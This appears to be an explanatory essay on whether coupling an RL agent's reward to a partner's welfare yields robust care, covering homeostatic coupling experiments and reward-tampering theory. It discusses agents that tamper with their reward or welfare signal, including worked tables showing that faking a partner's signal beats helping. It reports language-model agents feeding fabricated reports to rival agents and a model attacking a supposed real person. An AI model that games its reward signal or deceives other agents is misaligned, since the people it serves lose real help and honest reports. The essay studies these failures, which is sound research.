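# Can Coupling One Agent's Reward to Another's Produce Robust Care in Reinforcement Learning?

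## What reward coupling is and what would count as care

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn it a high numerical score (the reward). The reward usually depends only on the agent's own results, such as points won or food gathered. Reward coupling adds a term for a partner, so that the agent's reward also rises when the partner eats, wins or recovers. Some designers instead add the term to an internal state, such as hunger, from which they compute the reward. Researchers who train several agents together have used reward coupling for years to get selfish learners to cooperate.

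Whether reward coupling can do more than that is an open question. A coupled agent might learn to benefit others dependably, even when the partner changes or helping gets harder. Or it might learn only to keep the number representing the partner's welfare high, which is different from benefiting the partner and sometimes harmful.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has raised a version of this question in public. At a summit in New York in May 2026, he said that everybody is going for more intelligence when they should be concerned with making "beings that care about us", and that "nobody's putting much effort into that" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*). In September he told *The Atlantic* that the main concern of present systems "is not our well-being" but whatever goal people give them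 (quoted in Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*).

Hinton's fullest account of how one might build such a being came a little earlier, in an interview that Zhao (2025) published as a transcript in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. Hinton knows of only one case in which a much less intelligent creature controls a much more intelligent one, a baby controlling its mother. He says this works because evolution built a good deal into the mother. She "can't bear the sound of the baby crying", hormones act on her, and she "gets lots of rewards for being nice to the baby." He adds that she genuinely cares about the baby.

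The crying and the rewards are a fair description of reward coupling, since the baby's state affects the mother's reward through a sound. Genuine care is the hoped-for result. Hinton lists them side by side and does not explain how the one produces the other, or whether it does. He does say how an AI that cared would behave. Even if it could rewrite its own code, it would leave its concern for people alone, just as most mothers, if offered the chance to stop being bothered by crying, would refuse because the baby would suffer. The example is useful because a mother who minded only the noise would accept. By October 2026 he was instead asking whether developers could give a system a protective disposition that would persist even if it could modify its own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*, which relays the Spanish news agency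 EFE.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whose reply Lichtenberg also reports, does not accept the talk of beings. He holds that language-model researchers are creating "interactive fiction" and that nothing about inner experience follows from what a model outputs. He may be right, but the question about coupling doesn't depend on it, because we can find out what an agent will do for a partner, and how much it will give up to do so, without knowing whether it feels anything.

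### Agents, values and games

The standard mathematical setting for several agents learning in one world is the Markov game. Ivanov, Egorov and Shpilman (2021) give the usual definition in *Balancing Rational and Other-Regarding Preferences in Cooperative-Competitive Environments*. At each step the world is in some state, and each agent sees part of that state and picks an action. Together, the actions determine a separate reward for each agent and, with some randomness, the next state. So each agent's reward depends on what the others do, and its environment changes as they learn.

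An agent's policy gives the probability of each action it might take, given what it observes. Its return is the sum of its rewards over time, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor between 0 and 1. With a factor of 0.9, a reward two steps away is multiplied by 0.81. The value of a state is the agent's expected return from that state if it follows its policy.

An agent has to learn an estimate of these values, called the value function. After every step, a common learning method compares the value the agent had assigned to its previous state with the sum of the reward it just received and the discounted value of its new state. The method then moves the old estimate towards that sum. Over repeated updates, value spreads backwards from rewards to the events that precede them.

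Suppose agent A stands beside a lever that opens a gate, and the gate separates hungry agent B from food. Pulling the lever reduces A's reward by 1. Two steps later, B reaches the food and receives a reward of 10. If A weights B's reward at half its own and discounts future reward by a factor of 0.9 per step, the meal is worth 0.5 × 10 × 0.81 = 4.05 to A when it pulls the lever, so A gains by pulling. After enough repetitions, A's value function will assign a high value to "gate open, B on its way to the food", before B has eaten anything.

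The designer writes the reward function. The agent learns a value function and a policy, which remain after training, and the policy can then run without any reward. A may have learned that B should eat, but it could just as well have learned only to pull the lever. Both earn the same reward as long as the lever always feeds B, so we can't tell from the reward function which one A learned.

### The coupling formula

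In its simplest form the formula is

coupled reward = own reward + w × other's reward

The coupling weight w is how much one unit of the partner's reward counts relative to one unit of the agent's own. At w = 0 the agent is selfish, at w = 1 it treats the partner's gains like its own, and a negative w would make it spiteful. Designers can include a partner's reward in other ways, such as inequity aversion, which penalizes unequal rewards, but the weighted sum is the natural place to start.

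Papers write the coupling in different ways, which can mislead because the same coefficient can give the partner's reward different relative weights. Ivanov and colleagues train their agents on (1 − λ) × own reward + λ × social welfare, and call λ a prosociality coefficient. If social welfare is the sum of two agents' rewards, the expression simplifies to own reward + λ × other's reward, so λ equals w. If social welfare is the average instead, λ = 0.5 puts a weight of 0.75 on the agent's own reward and 0.25 on its partner's, so w is one third.

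Units raise a similar problem. The weight w has meaning only relative to the scales of the rewards, which a designer has to choose. Scoring B's meal at 10 rather than 1 in effect multiplies w by ten.

Because the formula is a sum, the coupled agent's value for a state is its own expected return plus w times the partner's. Ivanov and colleagues therefore train one component on the agent's own rewards and another on the social ones, and mix the two when the agent decides what to do. They do this to address credit assignment, the problem of working out which agent's action produced a gain that several of them share. To estimate the partner's return, a coupled agent has to predict how the partner's reward will respond to its actions, and it learns to do so from the partners and environments it trained with.

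Giving more weight to others' rewards is not always better. Ivanov and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that maximizes only the group's total reward. It would wait at a crossroads indefinitely to let others pass if that lowered the average arrival time. In their experiments, fully social agents sometimes concentrated all the available reward on one agent, while partly selfish agents refused to sacrifice their own reward in this way.

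The same paper notes that adding rewards also makes some outcomes unreachable. Suppose a single encounter can give the two agents 10 and 0, 0 and 10, or 4 and 4. The even split beats the first result only if w is above 1.5, and the second only if w is below two thirds, so no weight makes the agent choose it. One remedy is to replace the sum with the minimum, so that only the worse-off agent counts, but then timing matters. If two agents take turns earning 1 unit, the minimum is zero at every step, even though both have earned the same after two steps. An agent scored step by step would therefore get no reward for taking turns. For this reason, Ivanov and colleagues apply the welfare function to the agents' long-run values.

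### A prisoner's dilemma with a coupled agent

A social dilemma is a situation where each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all are worse off if they all do. The prisoner's dilemma is the smallest example. Two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A selfish agent does better by defecting whatever its partner does, so two selfish agents end up with 1 each when they could have had 3.

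Now give one agent a coupling weight of w. Its coupled reward becomes:

| The agent's choice | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 + 3w | 0 + 5w |
| Defect | 5 + 0w | 1 + 1w |

Cooperating with a cooperator gives the agent a higher coupled reward when 3 + 3w exceeds 5, that is, when w is above 2/3. Cooperating with a defector does so when 5w exceeds 1 + w, that is, when w is above 1/4. Each threshold is the payoff the agent gives up by cooperating, divided by the payoff its partner gains. With a cooperator, the agent gives up 2 and the partner gains 3. With a defector, the agent gives up only 1 and the partner gains 4, so the threshold is lower.

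Oddly, an agent with w between the two thresholds exploits a partner who cooperates and gives way to one who defects. At w = 0.5, it gets 5 for exploiting a cooperator and 4.5 for cooperating in return. Against a defector, it gets 2.5 for giving way and 1.5 for fighting back. The agent gives the other's reward the same weight in both cases, and the formula doesn't account for what the partner deserves or has done before.

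When two such agents play each other, neither mutual cooperation nor mutual defection is stable. In the stable pairings, one agent cooperates and the other exploits it, and chance early in training may decide which agent takes which role. An experimenter who saw only the cooperating agent would mistake it for a generous one. There is also an equilibrium in which both agents choose at random, each cooperating two thirds of the time when w = 0.5.

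The thresholds also depend on the game's payoffs. If the reward for exploiting a cooperator rises from 5 to 6, the agent must give up 3 to save its partner 3, so cooperating with a cooperator now requires a weight above 1. An agent with w = 0.7 would have cooperated before but will now exploit, even though its regard for the partner is the same.

### What the agent is coupled to

"The other's reward" can mean several things. The simplest is the raw reward, which the partner earns from the environment before any term for other agents is added. In a simulation, the designer can read it directly.

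The partner may itself be a coupled agent, however, in which case it also has a total reward that includes its regard for others. Coupling to that total can make an agent less considerate than coupling to the partner's raw reward, because the partner's regard for the agent increases the weight the agent puts on its own reward. Suppose agent 2 counts agent 1's raw reward at 0.7, and agent 1 counts agent 2's total at 0.7. Each unit agent 1 wins for itself adds 0.7 to agent 2's total, which adds a further 0.49 to agent 1's. Agent 1's own unit is then worth 1.49 to it, while agent 2's is still worth 0.7, so the effective weight on agent 2's reward falls to about 0.47. In the dilemma above, an agent that would cooperate with a cooperator at a weight of 0.7 exploits it at 0.47.

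If both agents couple to each other's totals, the regard runs in a circle. Write r1 and r2 for the raw rewards and R1 and R2 for the totals:

R1 = r1 + w·R2

R2 = r2 + w·R1

Substituting the expression for R2 into the line for R1 gives R1 = r1 + w·r2 + w²·R1. Moving the last term across and dividing leaves

R1 = (r1 + w·r2) / (1 − w²)

The division by 1 − w² comes from adding up the reward that passes back and forth between the agents. A unit earned by agent 1 adds w to agent 2's total, which adds w² back to agent 1's total, then w⁴ after the next round trip, and so on. At w = 0.5 the returning amounts are 1/4, 1/16 and so on, and they soon become negligible. At w = 0.9 they shrink slowly, and two agents earning 3 each end up with totals of 30. At w = 1 they don't shrink, so the sum grows without limit. Above 1 they grow, and although the formula still gives a number, that number is meaningless.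 At w = 2, for example, it gives minus one third of (r1 + 2·r2), so a gain for either agent would count as a loss.

When w is below 1, the full circle multiplies both raw rewards by the same factor, so the thresholds of 2/3 and 1/4 stay the same. This no longer holds with three agents, because agent 1's reward also includes agent 2's gains through agent 3, whose reward is coupled to agent 2's as well. If all three use w = 0.4, each weights another's raw reward at two thirds of its own. When all three share the same w, the feedback settles only if w is below one half.

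Raw and total rewards can be used only if there is a reward channel to read. People, animals and machines that somebody else built do not come with one, so a designer has to estimate their welfare from behaviour, such as a cry, a smile, a slowing gait or a thumbs-up. Hinton's mother has to do the same. In what follows, welfare is how well the other is actually doing, and the welfare signal is the quantity through which that welfare reaches the coupled agent's reward. A signal estimated from behaviour can clearly differ from welfare, since a baby may be ill and quiet. The two can differ even in a simulation with a perfect reading of the partner's raw reward, because that reward is itself somebody's attempt to write down what is good for the partner.

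### Four tests for robust care

From here on, "robust care" means a disposition to give something up to benefit another agent. The disposition must persist with new partners, in new settings, and when the welfare signal does not match the other agent's actual welfare. This definition gives four tests, and an agent can pass some and fail others.

An agent that cares will help even when helping lowers its own raw reward and the loss won't be made up later. This loss is real even though the agent's coupled reward goes up whenever it helps, just as a mother who is glad to get up at night for her child still loses sleep. An experimenter can vary the size of the loss to measure how much the agent cares. If an agent will give up 2 units to bring its partner 3, but will not give up 2.5, it is acting on a weight between 0.67 and 0.83 for its partner's reward. This implied weight is more useful than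 the w in the designer's formula because it describes the policy that training actually produced.

The help should also extend to partners the agent has never met. Agents that learn together develop habits that fit each other, so A may have learned to respond to B's particular way of waiting at the gate. Replacing B with a stranger who waits differently, or looks different, would show whether the implied weight drops.

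In a new setting, the action that used to help may no longer be available. If there is no lever and the hungry partner needs A to carry food across, or just to get out of the way, a habit of pulling levers will not help. A needs some understanding of what the partner lacks and what would supply it. If A does nothing, it may be indifferent or it may be unable to work out what would help, and these problems need different fixes.

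The hardest test makes A choose between raising B's welfare and raising the welfare signal. Suppose A learns of B's hunger from a gauge, and a button makes the gauge read "full" without feeding anyone. A can press the button or pull the lever, which this time will feed B without moving the gauge. Pressing the button would be signal manipulation, because it raises the signal without raising welfare. A could also turn away so that it no longer sees the gauge, which would be avoidance. The test is fair only if A could have discovered that the gauge can be wrong; otherwise pressing the button is an honest mistake. This is also the one test in which the coupled reward doesn't help, because it is computed from the gauge and is higher if A presses the button.

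Cooperation alone passes none of the four tests. A completely selfish agent (w = 0) will cooperate indefinitely in a repeated prisoner's dilemma if its partner cooperates until the agent defects and then defects forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, steady cooperation earns the agent 30, while a single betrayal followed by endless mutual defection earns it 14, so it gives up no reward overall by cooperating. It defects if the partner does not retaliate or if the game lasts only one round. Its reward never includes the partner's welfare or the signal that stands for it.

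## The view that coupling is what turns knowledge of need into help

A selfish agent can know exactly how hungry its partner is and still have no reason to feed it. Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, argue that an agent that merely observes another's need will keep looking after itself, but will start to help when the other's need becomes part of what it regulates. They take the idea from animals. The primatologist Frans de Waal had proposed that helping can grow out of a tie between one's own welfare and that of others, and people who see someone suffer often feel distress themselves and want to do something about it.

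Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy from affective empathy. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines cognitive empathy as understanding another person's feelings, perspective or situation, and affective empathy as resonating with that state emotionally. A good con artist needs cognitive empathy but can do without affective empathy.

Yoshida and Man define an agent as having cognitive empathy if its observations include a reading of its partner's internal state, and affective empathy if the partner's need counts towards the agent's own need. Neither label implies that the agent feels anything.

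### Reward as relief from a need

Yoshida and Man build their agents on homeostatic reinforcement learning, a theory of animal motivation. Homeostasis is the regulation of the body's internal state, such as its temperature or blood sugar, within the limits that keep it alive. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, wanted to explain where an animal's rewards come from. They give each regulated quantity an ideal level, called the setpoint, and define the animal's drive as its distance from the setpoints. The reward for an action is the amount by which it lowers the drive:

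reward = drive before − drive after

Food is therefore worth more to a hungrier agent. Suppose the setpoint for energy is 0, the drive is the square of the energy level, and a piece of food adds 0.1. For an agent at −0.5, eating lowers the drive from 0.25 to 0.16, a reward of 0.09. For an agent at −0.1, the same food lowers the drive from 0.01 to 0, a reward of only 0.01. An agent already at 0 would overshoot the setpoint and get a reward of −0.01.

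Keramati and Gutkin prove that seeking this kind of reward amounts to keeping the body stable. Write D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on for the drive at successive steps, and γ for the discount factor. The agent's return is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

and collecting the terms gives

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change D₀, so it can increase its return only by keeping its later drives low. This works only with discounting. If γ is 1, the drives between the start and the end cancel out, and an animal that nearly starves before eating its fill gets the same return as one that eats regularly.

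A learner of this kind can also act before a need arises. Keramati and Gutkin model an experiment in which animals received alcohol after a distinctive cue. At first the alcohol lowered their body temperature, but the drop faded over eight days. On the ninth day the animals received the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. A simulated homeostatic agent learned the same response.

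Homeostatic coupling adds the partner's drive to the agent's own:

coupled drive = own drive + w × partner's drive

Since reward is a fall in drive, this agent's reward is its own relief plus w times the partner's relief. This is the weighted sum from the previous section applied to relief from need, so the value of helping now depends on how badly off each agent is. For example, if w = 0.5 and an agent at −0.2 has one piece of food, eating it gives the agent a reward of 0.03. If the partner is at −0.5, passing the food gives half of 0.09, or 0.045, so the agent gains more by passing. If the partner is only at −0.3, passing gives 0.025, so the agent does better to eat.

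### Helping with and without coupling

Yoshida and Man's simplest experiment simplifies a study in which de Waal observed capuchin monkeys sharing food through a mesh. One agent, the possessor, has access to food, while the other, the partner, cannot act. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy turns low with a probability of 0.1 per step. At every step the possessor either eats, which makes its own energy high, or passes food, which makes the partner's energy high. The episode ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps.

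The experimenters trained four kinds of possessor, with 20 runs of each. They set the coupling weight at 0.5.

| Condition | Observes the partner's energy | Partner's drive counts | What the possessor learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | To eat, and rarely pass food |
| Cognitive | Yes | No | To eat, and rarely pass food |
| Affective | No | Yes | To pass food often, whatever the partner's state |
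| Full | Yes | Yes | To pass food selectively, when the partner was low |

Episodes could last up to 2,000 steps, but they became long only when the possessor's drive included the partner's. Without this coupling, observing the partner's hunger made almost no difference.

The coupled possessor that couldn't observe its partner fed it indiscriminately and kept it oversupplied. Coupling changed the agent's reward during training but not its observations, so the agent could learn that passing food tends to raise its reward but couldn't tell when the partner needed food. The possessor with both coupling and a view of the partner could time its help.

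Helping requires little sacrifice in this task, however. An agent's drive is 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.0 when it is low. A well-fed possessor that passes food instead of eating it takes a 10% chance of its own energy going low. This raises its drive by about 0.29 on average, while passing the food lowers a hungry partner's drive by about 2.94. Over a single step, any coupling weight above 0.1 therefore makes passing worthwhile. The experiment shows that a weight of 0.5 works, but it doesn't show that the agent would make a large sacrifice.

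Two further environments require more work from the possessor. In one, the agents are on a line of five positions, with the partner stuck at the left end and the food at the right. The possessor has to fetch food, carry it across and hand it over. Energy is now continuous and falls by 0.003 per step, and the episode ends if either agent's energy leaves the range from −1 to 1. Uncoupled possessors again did not learn to help. Coupled ones did, but those that couldn't see the partner's state fed it at many different energy levels, so the partner's drive varied widely. Surplus food is harmful here because it pushes the partner's energy past its setpoint.

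The last environment is a two-dimensional field where both agents can move, gather food and share it. An agent can't move if its energy falls below −0.7, and each agent also runs a small risk of an accident that immediately immobilizes it. An immobile agent slowly starves unless the other brings it food, which coupled agents learned to do. In one sequence illustrated by Yoshida and Man, an agent collects a food pellet, returns to its immobile partner and feeds it until it can move again. No such rescues appeared without coupling, even when the agents could observe each other's energy.

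### A controller small enough to take apart

Learned policies are hard to inspect, so Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, rebuilt the contrast in a small controller, specifying every part by hand instead of training it. The controller plans by simulating possible action sequences and scoring the internal state it predicts for itself after each one. Its distress is how far its energy falls below a setpoint, plus a share of the partner's shortfall set by a coupling weight.

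In a one-step task, the possessor starts with an energy of 0.55 and one piece of food, beside a partner at 0.20. The task is small enough for Sanyal to calculate exactly where the choice changes. Below a coupling weight of about 0.91, the possessor eats the food and finishes at 0.79, with the partner at 0.19. Above that weight, it passes the food and finishes at 0.54, with the partner at 0.44. Compared with eating, passing leaves the possessor with 0.25 units less energy and the partner with 0.25 more, a much larger sacrifice than in Yoshida and Man's food-sharing task.

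Sanyal also tested a rescue in a corridor, with food at one end, the partner at the other and a hazard between them. An uncoupled possessor collected and ate the food, then idled while the partner declined. Giving it access to the partner's state changed nothing. A coupled possessor carried the food across the corridor and handed it over at step 9 of 18. Coupling lowered the possessor's final energy from 0.745 to 0.605 and raised the partner's from 0.02 to 0.27.

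Unlike Yoshida and Man's agents, coupled possessors behaved identically in these tasks with or without a separate view of the partner. The difference arises because Sanyal's controller uses the coupled distress each time it plans, so the coupling itself gives it information about the partner's condition. In Yoshida and Man's agents, the coupling shapes the policy during training and supplies no information when the agent acts. "Coupling" can therefore mean either a signal that an agent uses while deciding or a reward used only in training.

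To test whether the coupling was responsible for the helping, Sanyal altered the controller in several ways. The helping continued after a sham change that left the coupling channel working, but it disappeared in both tasks when Sanyal cut the channel or fed it a wrong reading of the partner's energy. The planner and the available actions stayed the same throughout, so these results are good evidence that the helping depended on the channel carrying an accurate signal.

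Sanyal describes the planner as self-directed because its objective contains no separate term for the partner's welfare. The distinction is thin, because one of the four quantities in the controller's score is the coupled distress, so a hungry partner lowers the score directly. Sanyal replies that the partner's state alters the controller's own regulation before planning begins, and that cutting this link removes the helping. But deleting an explicit reward for the partner's welfare would also remove the helping, so this test can't distinguish the two designs.

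Stronger coupling didn't always produce a rescue. Sanyal tried five weights from 0 to 1 in the corridor under three levels of metabolic load, which set how fast energy drains and how much food restores. Under low load, the possessor helped at every weight from 0.25 upwards, though helping left it much worse off at 1 than at lower weights. Under medium and high load, no weight led to a rescue within the available time.

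### How much of the result was built in

An agent trained to maximize reward won't give up reward for something its reward leaves out. In the food-sharing task, passing food exposes the possessor to hunger and brings it no energy. Yoshida and Man work out before any training that a possessor concerned only with itself should always eat, and the uncoupled agents learned to do that. Their failure to help confirms that the training worked, but it is weak evidence about what knowledge of another's need can do in general. Sanyal acknowledges the same problem in the hand-built controller, where setting the coupling weight to zero removes the only path by which the partner's state could affect the score. Sanyal accepts that observation might support helping in a richer system.

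In Yoshida and Man's experiments, an uncoupled possessor at its setpoint had no selfish reason to feed its partner to keep the episode going, even though an episode ended if either agent failed. Homeostatic reward comes from relief, and an agent already at its setpoint has no more to gain. By the formula above, its future return is at most zero, so it loses nothing if the episode stops. Sanyal avoids the issue by letting the possessor continue after the partner dies.

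The two-dimensional field comes closest to a fair test of whether an agent will help for selfish reasons, because either agent may have an accident and need the other. But this gives an agent little incentive to keep its partner alive. Each agent has an accident about once in 2,000 steps, and with Yoshida and Man's discount factor of 0.99, a reward 300 steps away counts for about a twentieth of its full value. If accidents were common, or if partners returned favours, an uncoupled agent might well learn to use what it knows about its partner's need. The selfish agent in the repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperates for a similar reason.

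So the claim that knowledge changes nothing without coupling is too strong. It holds where the agent gives something up to help and gains nothing from it, which is also where care matters most. Even in those cases, the partner's need has to enter the agent's objective somehow, and these experiments compare only one way of including it with leaving it out. Their positive result is more informative. With a single term added to their reward, agents learned to fetch, carry and deliver food to a partner that could do nothing for them in return, without a hand-written rule for when to do it.

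A far more capable system also shows a gap between knowledge and conduct. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed a cybersecurity test for the UK AI Security Institute and told Anthropic's language model Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person. The model then judged the attack harmful more often when asked, but it attacked no less often. The study did not test coupling, so it doesn't show whether coupling would have closed the gap.

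It is also unclear how far "empathy" describes what the coupled agents have. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites a definition by the researchers de Vignemont and Singer, under which an empathizer shares another's state because it observes that state, and is aware that the other is the source. Sharing another's distress without recognizing where it came from is emotional contagion. A coupled drive adds two needs into one number, so a possessor with no view of its partner cannot tell which part of the total is whose, which is closer to contagion. A possessor with both coupling and a view of its partner has at least the information it would need to tell the two needs apart. Even when an animal or person helps, researchers disagree about whether the helper is responding to the other or relieving its own distress. The difference matters in practice because an agent that seeks only its own relief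 might get it by avoiding the other.

### The agents had a truthful signal

In Yoshida and Man's original experiments, the simulation supplies the partner's true energy to the coupled agent's reward. Nobody building an agent to care for people could do that, so *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) has the possessor infer its partner's state from outward expressions. Each expression is a set of five numbers that both agents can observe, computed from an agent's energy by a fixed function that is the same for both. The possessor learns to infer its own energy from its own expressions, then applies what it has learned to the partner's expressions, on the assumption that the two bodies work alike.

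Coupling was still necessary. On the five-position line, pairs with an uncoupled possessor survived for about 350 steps on average, roughly as long as an unfed partner takes to starve from its setpoint. Pairs whose possessor was coupled to the inferred state survived for 2,147 steps on average. This rose to 2,625 when the possessor could also observe the partner's expression, and to 2,812 when it observed the inferred energy instead, although the margins of error overlap.

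Unexpectedly, coupled pairs still survived for well over 1,000 steps on average when Yoshida and Man left the possessor's decoder untrained, so that it turned expressions into essentially arbitrary numbers. They don't have a full explanation. The numbers may have varied with the partner's energy closely enough that keeping them near zero usually meant feeding the partner. If so, the partner benefited because the possessor was regulating a quantity that didn't measure hunger but happened to vary with it.

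Inferring need from expressions is more realistic than reading it directly, but the partner still can't feign hunger, and the possessor has no action that would make a starving partner look well fed. Keramati and Gutkin point out that even an animal regulating its own body can be misled, because it estimates the value of food partly from taste, and very palatable food can lead it to overeat. None of the coupled agents had to choose between improving the signal and improving the partner's welfare, which is the hardest of the four tests for robust care. Sanyal's experiment with the wrong energy reading comes closest. The partner was as hungry as before, but the controller had no means of discovering the error and kept the food for itself.

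## The view that a coupled agent will manage the signal

Critics of reward coupling expect problems once an agent has alternatives to helping. The coupled reward includes w times the welfare signal, so anything that raises the signal raises the reward, whether or not it helps the other agent. If manipulating or avoiding the signal takes less effort than helping, an agent that learns to maximize its reward will tend to do that once it discovers how.

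### Tampering with a reward

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) work out when an agent has a reason to manage its reward signal. They separate the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designer had in mind, from the observed reward, which the agent actually receives. The process that produces the observed reward includes sensors, a program that turns their readings into a number, and often a way for a user to correct the program. An agent tampers when it influences this process inappropriately. It has what they call an instrumental goal to tamper if it can do so and would receive more reward as a result.

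Their running example is a grid where an agent pushes objects into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds there and no rocks. In one version, two tiles set the reward for each type of object, and the agent can change a setting by standing on its tile. An agent that maximizes reward sets both to +1 and then pushes both rocks and diamonds into the goal area. This is reward-function tampering, because the agent has changed how the program computes its reward.

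In another version, the agent can't touch the settings, but it can stick pictures of diamonds over its own camera. It covers its whole view with them, walks to the goal area and collects the maximum reward without moving any diamonds. This is input tampering, since the program works as written but receives false information. The extreme case is a "delusion box", in which the agent controls everything its reward function receives.

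For a coupled agent, the welfare signal is an input and the coupling weight w is part of the reward function. Forcing a hunger gauge to read "full" is therefore input tampering and counts as signal manipulation. An agent that set its own w to zero would be tampering with its reward function, which is a form of avoidance because the partner's distress would no longer affect its reward.

Looking away is harder to classify. Everitt and colleagues count a change to the input as tampering only if it goes beyond what the designer meant to allow. Their example of an acceptable change is an agent turning its head. So a designer could rule out all tampering and still end up with an agent that never looks at its partner.

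An agent has less reason to tamper with the readings that determine its reward if it also uses them to decide what to do, because corrupting them deprives it of information it needs. If the reward function has its own sensor, the agent loses nothing by corrupting that sensor's readings. Yoshida and Man's coupled possessors that could not observe their partner were in this position, and they would have had little reason not to tamper if they had had the means.

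### Why a larger weight doesn't help

Suppose the partner's welfare signal is −3 and a coupled agent has four options. It can do nothing. It can help, which raises the signal to −1 but carries a penalty of 1. It can look away, which removes the signal from its reward and carries no penalty. Or it can force a false signal of +5, which carries a penalty of 1.

| Option | Coupled reward | w = 0.1 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 | w = 2 |
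|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −3w | −0.3 | −1.5 | −3 | −6 |
| Help | −1 − w | −1.1 | −1.5 | −2 | −3 |
| Look away | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Force a false signal | −1 + 5w | −0.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 9 |

If the agent has only the first two options, it helps whenever w is above 1/2, as the designers of coupling hope. Once it can look away, it never helps, because looking away yields 0 and helping yields −1 − w, which is negative at every positive weight. It ignores its partner by looking away when w is below 1/5, and above that it forces the signal, deceiving itself about the partner.

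Raising w, the natural response to an agent that doesn't help, makes things worse here. Looking away beats helping by 1 + w and forcing beats it by 6w, so both margins grow with w. When the partner's distress hurts the agent more, the agent gains more by getting rid of the reading.

A designer could penalize the agent for looking away. The penalty would have to exceed 1 + w, so it too must rise with the weight. More generally, a fixed penalty fails when the competing reward is large enough. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) calculates the threshold for a small simulated world where an agent can fetch water for a thirsty person or do its own task. A penalty of 1,000 for letting the person go without water fails once the task is worth more than 1,003.

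Avoidance is easier to remedy, because it depends on where the scale has its zero. Suppose the designer adds 5 to every reading, so that the suffering partner registers as +2 and a helped one as +4. Looking away still gives 0, but doing nothing now gives 2w and helping gives −1 + 4w, so helping is the best of the three when w is above 1/2. The agent now loses reward if it looks away from its partner. But it would also gain by finding more partners to look at, however badly off they were, and forcing the signal still beats helping by 6w.

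If the homeostatic agents of the previous section could cut their own coupling channel, which Sanyal cut by hand, they would have a reason to. A drive is never below zero, so a partner's drive can only add to the agent's own. A partner that the agent no longer registers is therefore as good for the agent's reward as one in perfect health.

### Sympathy as a reason to look away

People also turn away from suffering. *Social drives 1* (Steven Byrnes, 2025) treats this as a predictable effect of sympathy. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who tries to describe human social instincts as parts of the brain's reward function, proposes that a single circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem underlies both compassion and spite. He sorts the rewards it produces into four streams. One of these, Sympathy Reward, gives a person pleasure when friends or people they admire seem happy, and displeasure when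 they seem to suffer. This is reward coupling with a positive weight. The circuit is a hypothesis, but the argument about motives depends only on the familiar fact that other people's suffering is unpleasant to be around.

Byrnes lists five ways someone can suffer without setting off an observer's sympathy. The observer may not be thinking about them, or may be paying attention without reacting to them as a person, for instance by focusing on a deformity instead of the face. If the observer regards them as an enemy, their suffering feels good to the observer. If they seem unimportant, the observer feels less. They may also seem to be doing well when they aren't.

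In the coupling formula, inattention and dehumanization remove the partner's term, enmity makes w negative, and unimportance shrinks w. The signal itself is wrong only in the last case. Designers usually treat w as a constant, but on this account a person's w changes with how they see the other.

It can also change because the person wants it to. The displeasure of sympathy stops if the sufferer recovers or if any of the five failures occurs, so sympathy gives people a motive to bring those failures about. The simplest way is to look elsewhere and think about something else. People can also talk themselves into believing that the sufferer is an enemy, hardly counts as a person, doesn't matter much or is really fine. Byrnes finds all this so easy to explain that he is puzzled instead by why anyone ever pays attention to a suffering friend. He argues mainly from everyday experience and doubts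 that psychology experiments could settle the matter, since almost any result would be easy to explain afterwards.

Sympathy can also go wrong when we read someone's feelings accurately. If we are moved by how someone feels, we have some motive to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy person's drink, or to put them against their wishes into a machine that supplies pleasant experiences. Byrnes adds lobotomies as a historical case. The person with the spiked drink really does feel better, so the improvement in mood isn't faked. Whether this counts as signal manipulation depends on what welfare is. If welfare includes living as one chooses, then mood is only a signal of it, and the drug improved the person's mood without improving their welfare.

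Someone who knows that you care about their feelings can also influence you by displaying feelings, so they have a reason to exaggerate them or even work themselves into having them. In the example above, an agent with w = 0.4 won't help, because raising the signal from −3 to −1 adds only 0.8 to its reward, while the effort of helping subtracts 1. If the partner pretends beforehand that the signal is −4, the same help appears to raise it by 3, which would add 1.2, so the agent helps.

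Language-model agents already try to manipulate each other with false reports. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested agents that shared a computing cluster, where one agent could not finish any work unless another gave way. One agent reported that another user had sent it many fabricated stories, including reports of broken machines and a claim that the simulation was over. It said it had checked them all and refused to give way, though it accepted that one breakdown was real. Such checking protects an agent only when it can verify a claim independently, which it often cannot do when the claim is about how somebody feels.

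### Rewards from human satisfaction

Silver and Sutton (2025), two leading figures in reinforcement learning, expect the next large advances in AI to come from agents that learn mainly from their own experience. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they argue that if a human expert judges an agent's action before anyone knows its consequences, as is usual, the agent can never discover a strategy that the expert fails to appreciate. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which are based on measurements of what happens after the agent acts. People can provide some of these measurements, for example by reporting whether a cake tasted good or how much their head still hurts.

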